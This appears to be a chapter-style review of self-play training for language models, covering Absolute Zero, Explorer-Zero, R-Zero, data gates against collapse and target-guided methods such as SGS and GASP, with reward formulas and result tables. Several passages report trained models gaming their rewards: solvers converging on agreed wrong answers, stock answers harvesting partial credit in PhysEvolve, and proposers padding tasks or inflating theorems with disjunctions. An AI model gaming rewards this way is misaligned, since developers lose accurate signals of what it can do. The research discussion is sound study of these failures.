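Programs are an unusually good source of practice goals because a proposer can express almost any calculation as a program, and a computer can run it to find the correct answer without interpreting an image or a caption. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this to bring the proposer-solver loop from grid worlds to language models. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), writes small programming problems and learns by solving them, without training on any problems written by people.

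### Three problems from one program

AZR builds its problems from triplets: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. Hiding one part makes a problem. Take a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, with the input [1, 2, 3, 4] and the output 6:

| Type | What the solver sees | What it has to find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
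| Abduction | The program and the output | An input that gives 6 | Runs the program on the solver's input |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Runs the solver's program on hidden inputs |

In abduction, any input that produces the given output counts as correct, so [6] would be accepted. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes ten new inputs and a description. The solver sees only half of the examples, so it can't pass with a program that merely lists the answers it was shown.

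### One round of training

The same language model plays both roles, with different prompts. For deduction and abduction, a round goes like this:

1. The model reads six earlier triplets and writes a new program and input that should differ from them.
2. The system runs the program. It must return a result without an error, avoid a list of forbidden modules, and give the same output on a second run.
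3. Every valid triplet goes into a buffer of past tasks. The buffer supplies the examples for step 1 and fills any gaps when too few new proposals are valid.
4. The model tries each new problem eight times. The share of correct answers is the solve rate, s.
5. The model answers a batch of problems as the solver, and Python checks the answers.
6. One update changes the model's weights, using the rewards from both roles.

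The buffer starts with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and the model adds more triplets before training begins. Step 2 determines which proposed tasks enter training. It checks only validity, so a valid triplet enters the buffer even if its difficulty earns the proposer no reward.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. A proposal that fails the checks counts as badly formatted too. Because typical rewards differ between roles and types of problem, the update compares each reward r only with others of the same kind:

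advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for one role and one type of problem, so rewards are compared within six separate groups. Suppose proposals earn 0.3 on average and answers earn 0.7. A proposal that earns 0.4 is above average for a proposal, but training would discourage it if it were compared with the overall average of 0.5.

### Which problems earn the proposer most

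The reward for a valid proposal is

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Harder problems therefore earn more as long as the solver succeeds at least once, but it will often fail all eight attempts at a very hard problem, which then earns nothing.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected reward from n attempts is

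(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second subtracts the cases where every attempt fails, because the rule gives 0 there instead of 1. The expected reward is highest at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), which is about 0.26 for eight attempts.

The table compares this with AMIGo's teacher, whose expected reward is p − 0.3 if every success is slow enough to count:

| True chance of success | AZR's proposer | AMIGo's teacher |
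|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | −0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| 26% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.70 |

AZR's proposer earns the most reward for problems that the solver gets wrong about three times out of four. AMIGo's teacher would lose reward for proposing goals that its student failed that often. AMIGo measures difficulty by counting the steps the student takes to reach a goal, so it can reward the teacher for goals that the student reliably reaches. AZR's reward depends only on whether answers are right or wrong, so the solver's failure rate is its only measure of difficulty.

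The optimum also depends on how many attempts the system makes. It would be 50% with two attempts, 37% with four and 6% with 64. The figure of 26% is therefore partly a by-product of how AZR measures difficulty. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward with that of R-Zero, another system that writes its own problems. R-Zero's proposer earns 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition, so it earns the most for problems that the solver gets right half the time. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, rather than checking answers with Python.

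Like the learnability score, AZR's reward can favour problems that the solver can only guess at. For a program that scrambles its input in a long calculation and returns True or False, the proposer would earn about 0.50 on average, more than three quarters of the maximum. The reward also has no term for whether a problem helps with anything people want done. Later systems such as SGS and CompassPlay try to add one.

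### Results in mathematics and programming

Zhao and colleagues trained several open-weight models this way and tested them on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The scores are averages before and after training, and "B" stands for billions of parameters:

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
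| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The two 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on programs. The 7B coder model scored 50.4 overall, higher than the 48.6 of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. In mathematics alone, it scored 39.1, while the best of the models trained on mathematics problems scored 45.8.

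Zhao and colleagues contrast AZR's gains in mathematics with those of six models trained on human-written programming problems, which gained only 0.65 points on average. The comparison is a bit unfair because four of the six started from instruction-tuned models, which were already much better at mathematics (the standard one scored 37.0) and had less room to improve. The other two started from the same coder model as AZR and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than AZR's 15.2.

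Whether larger models benefit more is less clear. The coder models gained 5.7 points overall at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B, which Zhao and colleagues take as an encouraging sign. But the gain for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models rose only from 7.0 points at 7B to about 8.0 at 14B.

With newer models the order is reversed, and the smaller model gains more. Yu and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, list Absolute Zero results for two Qwen3 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. The 4B model gained 5.0 points and the 8B model gained 2.9. The 8B model started with a higher score, so it may have had less room to improve.

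The Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the same model trained on human-written mathematics problems. It also produced some alarming reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment".

### How much the trained proposer adds

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using the general-purpose 7B model:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 46.8 |
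| Proposer prompted but not trained | 45.4 |
| No earlier triplets shown to the proposer | 43.8 |
| No induction problems | 43.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 43.3 |

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty makes the loop adversarial, but this reward added only 1.4 points. Showing the proposer earlier triplets, so that it could write something different, added 3.0 points.

One likely reason is that a language model starts with a fair idea of what a programming problem looks like, while AMIGo's teacher starts with random weights and has to learn which goals are useful. The "untrained" proposer also changes whenever the solver learns, because the two share weights. As another explanation, Zhao and colleagues suggest that training one network for both roles may make the roles interfere with each other.

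### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the problems used in this last stage of training. The starting models had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code, and the 7B coder model scored 56.6 on programming before it wrote any problems for itself.

People also supplied the Python interpreter, the three problem types, the validity checks, the prompts and both reward rules. The proposer can write new programs, but it can't invent a fourth problem type. It can't use programs with random results either, because their answers would be harder to check.

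Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes a system that comes closer to using no data. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford started with two untrained models. One writes short programs that produce sequences of symbols, and the other learns to predict the next symbol. The first model gets feedback on how much its sequences help the second one learn.

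With more computation, the second model became better at predicting real text, images, music and DNA, none of which it had seen in training. However, the researchers stress that their method can't teach a system facts about the world. AZR gets such facts from its pretrained model.

### Finding tasks by exploring

AZR's problems are self-contained, but the tasks an agent can do in a house or a set of apps depend on what is already there. A proposer that hasn't looked in the cabinets can't know whether there is a plate to wash. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solves this much as asymmetric self-play does, by making the proposer do each task before setting it. The proposer and solver are both language models, but here they train separately and take turns.

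1. The proposer explores the environment and declares a possible task.
2. It carries out the task. Along the way it can mark subtasks that it has completed, and the system saves the state at each of these checkpoints.
3. It submits a final description in words, and the system saves the final state.
4. The environment resets, and the solver receives only the description.
5. The verifier compares the states the solver reaches with the saved ones. The solver earns 1 for completing the task. Otherwise it earns the fraction of checkpoints it reached.

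In an early round in a simulated house, the proposer put a spoon in a drawer and set that as the task. In a later round, it took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, marked that as a subtask and put the plate back.

Checkpoints help most when the solver nearly always fails. Explorer-Zero learns by comparing 16 attempts at the same task, and without checkpoints it learns nothing if they all fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail about 85% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take 299 attempts. With checkpoints, an attempt that completes two subtasks scores higher than one that completes none. By the end of training on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents control with code, about 22% of the solver's attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% in a version without subtasks.

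Under this rule, a failed attempt can earn full reward when a task has only one checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A solver that cools the plate but never puts it back has reached that checkpoint, so it earns 1, the same as for finishing the task.

The proposer's reward for a valid task is

1 − |2s − 1| + 0.3K + 0.3A

where s is the solve rate over eight attempts, K is the number of different subtasks and A is the number of kinds of action the proposer used. In AppWorld, each app counts as one kind of action. The difficulty term is highest at a solve rate of 50%, but it is never more than 1. A task with three subtasks and two kinds of action earns 1.5 from the other terms, even if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

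This could encourage the proposer to pad its tasks. Liu and colleagues looked for padding by tracing which of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task, and found that a larger share did so with subtasks than without. There was still some padding. In one task about making a playlist, the proposer marked logging in as a subtask, against the instructions in its prompt.

The main tests used AppWorld and two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The AppWorld scores below are for a 30B model and the others for a 4B model. The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks completed:

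| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging, a method with a fixed proposer | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Training on self-made tasks did not match training on human-written ones in any of the three environments, but on AppWorld it came within three points. The small gap matters because AppWorld's creators spent five months producing its data. Training on both kinds of task worked best, but the agents in the last row had 200 steps of Explorer-Zero training on top of the 150 steps on human-written tasks, so some of the gain may come from training longer.

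Exploration made a large difference. In AppWorld, a proposer that wrote tasks from a description of the environment, without exploring it, brought the solver to only 29.5%. A proposer that explored brought it to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised that to 59.7%. In ScienceWorld, the proposer that didn't explore left the solver at 4.8%, below where it started. Adding subtasks changes both the tasks and the solver's reward, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. All three versions trained the proposer, so there is no equivalent of AZR's test with an untrained one.

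Explorer-Zero's verifier is strict about what it compares, but in AppWorld it looks only at apps that the proposer changed and the task description mentions. A solver that made the right playlist and also deleted someone's email would pass. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that the checks measure whether a task is complete, not whether it is safe or appropriate.

### What laboratories disclose

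In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes a similar loop in its own training. It defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and trains a model to write better tasks using difficulty and correctness as rewards. For coding tasks, a separate agent repairs errors and adjusts parts that are too easy or too hard. DeepSeek also turns failures that its employees report into new tasks, which ties some of the training to real work.

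A model can write tasks that it usually can't do. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model that wrote the synthetic practice tasks solved only 12% of a sample of 50. The best commercial model solved 62%, so at least 31 of the 50 were possible, and broken tasks alone don't explain the low score. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone substantially improved performance on other tasks.

Other systems adapt the tasks they generate without rewarding a proposer for difficulty. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a system that turns skills shared by users into tasks for agents, then uses the agents' failures to adjust later tasks.

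In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind prompted its Gemini model to set tasks for an agent that plays video games. Gemini also watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed list of tasks in a game that was new to it, the agent succeeded at less than a quarter before training and at all of them afterwards. Gemini's scores served for both training and testing, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly. A second experiment gives better evidence, because after practising on tasks that Gemini set, the agent could follow people's instructions far enough through the game to build a shelter within an hour, which it could not do before.

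Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much less. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic confirms that it used synthetic data, some of it from unreleased models, but does not say who or what chose the training tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it also lists synthetic data generated by other models. The newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the training data and methods of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 models as undisclosed. None of these documents shows whether either company rewards a model for writing problems that are hard but solvable.

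## How training collapses when bad tasks get in

In AZR, Python rejects programs that don't run properly and supplies the correct answers for the rest. Few subjects have a tool like this. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models in mathematics without one, treating the solver's most common answer to each question as correct. The models improved for a while and then got worse.

### When the solver writes the answer key

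R-Zero starts with two copies of one language model, which become the proposer and the solver. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct.
3. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
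4. The solver trains for 15 steps on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

The proposer's reward for a question is

max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − C/B)

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, B is the number of questions in the batch, and C is the number in the same group of similarly worded questions. Suppose five of the ten answers are "12" and the other five all differ. Then p is 0.5, and the question earns 1 minus the repetition penalty. It earns this whether the true answer is 12 or 15, and even if the question makes no sense. The formula is meant to reward difficulty, but it measures only how much the solver's answers agree.

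A question with a wrong label can also pass the filter in step 3. The filter still helps, since removing it lowered the average score by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 points in general reasoning.

Huang and colleagues checked samples of the labels against answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The table shows the results for their 4B model:

| Rounds of training | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Mathematics score |
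|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5 |

The questions were getting harder. A copy of the solver saved after the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. As the questions became too hard for the solver, its most common answer was wrong more often.

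Wrong labels may not be the main reason for the drop in the fourth round, though. A 0.6B model started to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model reached its best score with only 49% correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases. The drop was fairly small, and the 4B model stayed well above its starting score.

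There is some evidence that the questions lose variety. When Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero again, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It rose later, but mainly because the questions had become much longer. Variety and length stayed stable with their own method, which shows the proposer up to five human-written examples and trains the solver on human-written problems as well.

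### Why voting works at first

For a single question, rewarding the most common answer can only make the model more certain of the answer it already tends to give. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is right. This makes R-Zero's early gains surprising.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training update combines the effects of many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel out, while the correct labels push it in a shared direction.

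To test this, the researchers corrupted correct rewards in two ways and compared each resulting update with the correct one. A score of 1 meant the two updates had the same direction, 0 meant their directions were unrelated, and −1 meant they were opposite. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random gave a score of about 1. Flipping the same share by penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones gave 0.29. When this second method flipped 31%, the score was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the correct direction.

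These results come from training runs of about 20 steps on existing problems. Even there, true labels worked better in the end. On a standard mathematics test, the most common of 64 answers was correct for 74.7% of problems at the start, 77.2% after training with voting, and 84.5% after training with true labels. A proposer could make training worse by writing many questions that cause the same mistake, because those errors would no longer cancel out, but Wilson and colleagues didn't test one.

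Longer training can collapse even without a proposer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 17,400 existing mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as its reward for agreement jumped. It had started to produce almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question. The researchers recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when.

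### Separating the gate from the reward

Most attempts to prevent such collapses change the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of which tasks enter training matters more. They tested the effects of the reward and the choice of tasks separately in a loop much like AZR's, in which one 4B model writes short Python programs and predicts their output.

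A data gate controls which proposed tasks the solver trains on. The strict gate, much like AZR's validity check, admits only programs that run without errors and give the same output twice. With the gate off, the system admits anything it can read as a task.

The solver gives 16 answers to each problem. Under the grounded reward, an answer earns 1 if it matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. Under the self-consistency reward, answer aᵢ earns the share of all n answers that agree with it, including itself:

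R(aᵢ) = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = aᵢ]

where 1[aⱼ = aᵢ] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the program really returns 6:

| The 16 answers | Grounded reward | Self-consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen say 8 | 0 each | 1 each |
| Fifteen say 8, one says 6 | 0 for each 8, 1 for the 6 | 0.94 for each 8, 0.06 for the 6 |
| Sixteen say 6 | 1 each | 1 each |

In the second row, the only correct answer earns 1/16, far below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. Once all 16 answers agree, none is above average, so the model stops learning from the problem even if every answer is wrong.

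The proposer's reward is

1 − α

where α is the share of eight new attempts that match a reference answer. For a grounded proposer, the reference is the program's real output. For an ungrounded one, it is the output that the proposer itself claimed the program would have. Unlike AZR's rule, this formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver never gets right.

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations. They repeated them in a small language made for the experiment, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ADD(x, MAX(y, 2)) gives 8 when x is 3 and y is 5. The model had never seen this language, and every valid expression has exactly one answer, which is always a whole number. The table shows the accuracy after training:

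| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Strict | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Strict | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Strict | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
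| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the strict gate reached 0.67 or more, and every run without it fell below 0.01. The same split appeared on two tasks that the model had not practised, predicting a program's input and writing code. With the gate on, the self-consistency reward worked nearly as well as the grounded one. The run whose rewards used no correct answers still depended on Python, because Python determined which programs entered training.

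Without the gate, the solvers with the self-consistency reward learned to agree on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues found that the gap between this reward and the solver's real accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. The solver's 16 answers almost always agreed, which earned it nearly the maximum reward, but its accuracy had fallen to almost zero.

This doesn't show that the model acquired agreement as a final objective. The designers chose to reward agreement, and training produced it. Pu and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the model's answers, not whether it would still favour agreement after the reward was removed.

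The solvers with the grounded reward collapsed for a different reason. Without a gate, training filled up with programs that have no stable output, such as one that prints a set of words in a different order each run. A solver can't reliably predict such an output, so the grounded reward carries very little information for it to learn from. This explains why the solver didn't improve, but it is less clear why its accuracy fell from 14% to under 1%.

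In the small language, where unstable outputs are impossible, the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy without a gate. Pu and colleagues say that the language serves as the gate there. But each accuracy in that column comes from 150 test problems, so it has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This makes the scores of 0.60 to 0.63 with the gate hard to distinguish from the 0.58 that one grounded solver reached without it. Sampling error is too small to explain the drops to 0.38 and 0.18.

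### A truthful proposer that made things worse

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for self-consistency, the Python runs collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one, even though the grounded proposer measures difficulty against the correct answers.

But the solver never gets those answers. According to Pu and colleagues, a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which are the easiest for the solver to reach agreement on. The better problems therefore only teach it to agree faster. With the strict gate, training with the same pair of rewards reached an accuracy of 0.67.

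I would treat this explanation as tentative, though the speed difference is in the reported curves.

The same paper argues that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean tasks speed up the collapse. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer also ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18.

### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then weakened the gate so that it still admitted every valid program but also admitted each invalid one with probability ε. They tried seven values of ε between 0 and 1, using the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency reward.

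The training signal deteriorated at a much lower leak rate than test accuracy did. At a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy on predicting outputs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak of 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

At a 40% leak, the score on a broader mix of tests was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below that value only at a 70% leak. A developer who watched only this score could have missed that the model had lost the skill it was practising.

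The damage from a given leak rate depends on how often the proposer writes invalid tasks, which can change during training. If nine out of ten proposals are invalid and 5% of the invalid ones leak through, 100 proposals yield 10 valid tasks and an average of 4.5 invalid ones, so 31% of the admitted tasks are bad.

Training on a fixed set of problems seems to tolerate more errors than self-play does. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, mislabeled some of the models' training problems. For a Llama model on mathematics and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, test performance suffered once at least half the labels were wrong. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but Pu and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference, which is that bad tasks in self-play also affect what the proposer writes next, so errors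 can build up.

Starting the leak later didn't help. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a gate that stayed strict. Oddly, a gate that leaked 5% throughout did much better, at 0.668. This may be due to chance differences between runs, and Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much results vary.

A strict gate doesn't keep the solver improving forever either. The solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems, and then more slowly as it practised old ones. It stopped improving after about 440 steps, by which time fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the training pool. Loosening the gate didn't fix this, and the researchers suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

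### Whether a better reward could replace the gate

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable and that no reward is enough without one. Their experiments support this for the rewards they tried, on one kind of task with one 4B model. The claim about rewards holds only for Python, since the grounded solvers in the small language did not collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, presents the result as a central finding about self-play, but no other team seems to have replicated the experiment.

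Changes to the reward can prevent some collapses. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that uses the original questions and rephrased versions. The accuracy of its majority answers stayed stable in tests where that of ordinary voting fell sharply.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied how large a bonus for rare answers must be to prevent collapse. Their theory predicts that if the system adds the bonus before it rescales the rewards within each group, the bonus needs a weight above 1/ln(G − 1) for groups of G answers, or about 0.37 for 16 answers. If the system adds the bonus afterwards, the predicted minimum weight is two to three times as large.

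In their test on mathematics problems, the bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was correct, but a single answer was less likely to be correct than with ordinary voting. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. Such exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but a separate method has to select it.

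These methods used existing problems, so they don't show that a better reward would work with a proposer that writes broken ones. A gate also can't make up for every bad reward. *PhysEvolve* (2026) describes self-play on physics questions, with partial credit for answers close to the correct value. On one type of question, the average reward was 0.373 even though no answer in 100 rounds was exactly right. The model had learned to give stock answers that were often close enough for partial credit.

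Developers can combine a validity filter with a difficulty reward. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) trains its solver only on problems that pass such a filter and rewards the proposer for problems of intermediate difficulty.

A gate that keeps out bad tasks is harder to build for subjects such as literary interpretation, where no program can decide whether a question has a good answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that proposers in such subjects tend to write tidy, familiar tasks and neglect things like subtle metaphors. Without a reliable measure of how often the solver succeeds, their tasks may also swing between trivial and far too hard. Even where a strict gate is possible, it checks only that a task is valid, so a proposer can still fill training with valid but useless tasks.

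## Tying generated tasks to the tasks people want done

Neither a data gate like the one Pu and colleagues tested nor a difficulty reward accounts for what people want the solver to do. A theorem can be true, provable and suitably hard without helping with any theorem mathematicians care about.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a language model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In one experiment, the proposer wrote practice theorems without seeing these targets and earned reward only for difficulty. It produced many theorems that the solver found hard but could sometimes prove, yet the solver proved no more of the targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. AMIGo failed similarly on its harder puzzles when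 its teacher got no share of the extrinsic reward.

### Showing the proposer an unsolved target

Bailey and colleagues' own method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), gives the proposer a specific target for each theorem it writes. Copies of one 7B model, already trained to write Lean proofs, act as the solver, the proposer (which they call the conjecturer) and a guide that scores the proposer's work. Each round goes like this:

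1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver and the proposer both update.

The proposer's reward is the product of two terms:

R = R_solve × R_guide

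R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, but it drops to 0 if the solver never succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. For R_guide, the guide rates the new theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also sets redundancy to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and to 0 otherwise. Then

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

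except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. Suppose the solver proves each of three new theorems in two of its eight attempts, and none of them is among the easiest 30%:

| New theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | R_guide | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful step with a simple conclusion | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Unrelated theorem with a simple conclusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
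| Useful step buried among unrelated alternatives | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pure difficulty reward would give all three theorems 0.75. The guide's formula is fairly lenient, since the tidy but irrelevant theorem in the second row still gets more than half the reward of a useful one. This may not matter much in practice, because the proposer has the target in its prompt, and the average guide score started high and stayed high.

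Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved once any attempt had proved it. They fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far and estimated where it would level off. The estimate for SGS was 7% higher than for the best method that used reinforcement learning alone. In the actual runs, reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after four million outputs. SGS proved almost 10% of those, or about 130, but it had twice as many outputs, eight million.

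The 7B model trained with SGS also solved more targets than a 671B model from the same family, but the conditions strongly favoured the small model. The large model had four attempts at each theorem, about 13,300 in total, while the small model produced 6.3 million outputs and trained on the targets throughout.

### What the guide adds

Removing the guide lowered the estimated long-run solve rate from 67.1% to 65.5%. The estimate varies by about 1.1 points when the researchers refit the curve to random halves of the data, so this 1.6-point drop is not much larger than the noise. Most of the advantage over reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from showing the proposer unsolved targets. A proposer that saw the targets but was never trained also helped somewhat, until the solver mastered the kinds of theorem that the proposer wrote.

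The guide had a much clearer effect on the theorems themselves. Without it, the share of theorems that concluded with a disjunction (a claim of the form "A or B or C") rose to over 80%, compared with under 10% among the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A disjunction is true if any one of its parts is true, so a proposer can keep adding clauses to a provable theorem without making it false. If the extra clauses make the proof harder to find, the difficulty reward goes up. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, though Bailey and colleagues don't test it. Without the guide, the proposer gave the solver more provable theorems to train on, but the solver proved fewer targets.

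During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated theorems, identified flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. The final instructions explicitly penalise disjunctions of unrelated clauses, so the guide's success against them is weak evidence that it would catch a flaw nobody had noticed. OMNI's filter for boring tasks has the same limitation. The guide also doesn't learn during self-play, and the researchers expect that the hardest targets will require one that does.

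### When the solver's answers become too alike

SGS can also fail because the solver trains with reinforcement learning, which often makes a language model's answers less varied. If the solver writes nearly the same proof every time, its eight attempts at a theorem tend to all succeed or all fail, and the proposer gets no reward in either case.

Bailey and colleagues saw this with CISPO, a training method that compares each answer with others to the same problem. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The long-run solve rate was about the same as when they used CISPO without practice theorems. For their main experiments, they instead trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems with a solve rate of 50% or less. The solver's answers then stayed varied, and the proposer kept receiving a useful signal.

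### Starting from problems that people wrote

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, also start from targets that the solver can't reach, this time in programming. They selected 146 of 601 competition problems that their 7B model failed in all 100 attempts, even after several training runs. The proposer sees one of these and writes an easier version, which the system accepts if the solver gets it right 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of that easier problem, which the system accepts if the solver gets it right 10% to 50% of the time.

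During this second step, Jana and colleagues hid the original problem from the proposer so that it would build on what the solver can do instead of copying surface features of the target. A filter also rejects any problem too similar to one already accepted.

On 216 newer problems, the share the model solved at least once in 20 attempts was 2.5% higher than with AZR's unguided self-play. The model also solved some of the 146 problems that no other method had solved. However, ordinary reinforcement learning on the human-written problems did about as well on the newer ones, so the method has a clear advantage only over self-play without targets.

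A weaker link is to show the proposer a few human-written questions, as Yu and colleagues do. Although each prompt holds at most five, they come from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 questions, which is 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, with no human questions | 48.2 | 53.7 |
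| 1% of the human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All 232,000 human questions, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Self-play with 5% of the questions did slightly better than the full set for the 8B model, but clearly worse for the 4B model. The comparison with R-Zero doesn't show how much the examples improved the proposer's questions, because the solver also trained on human questions.

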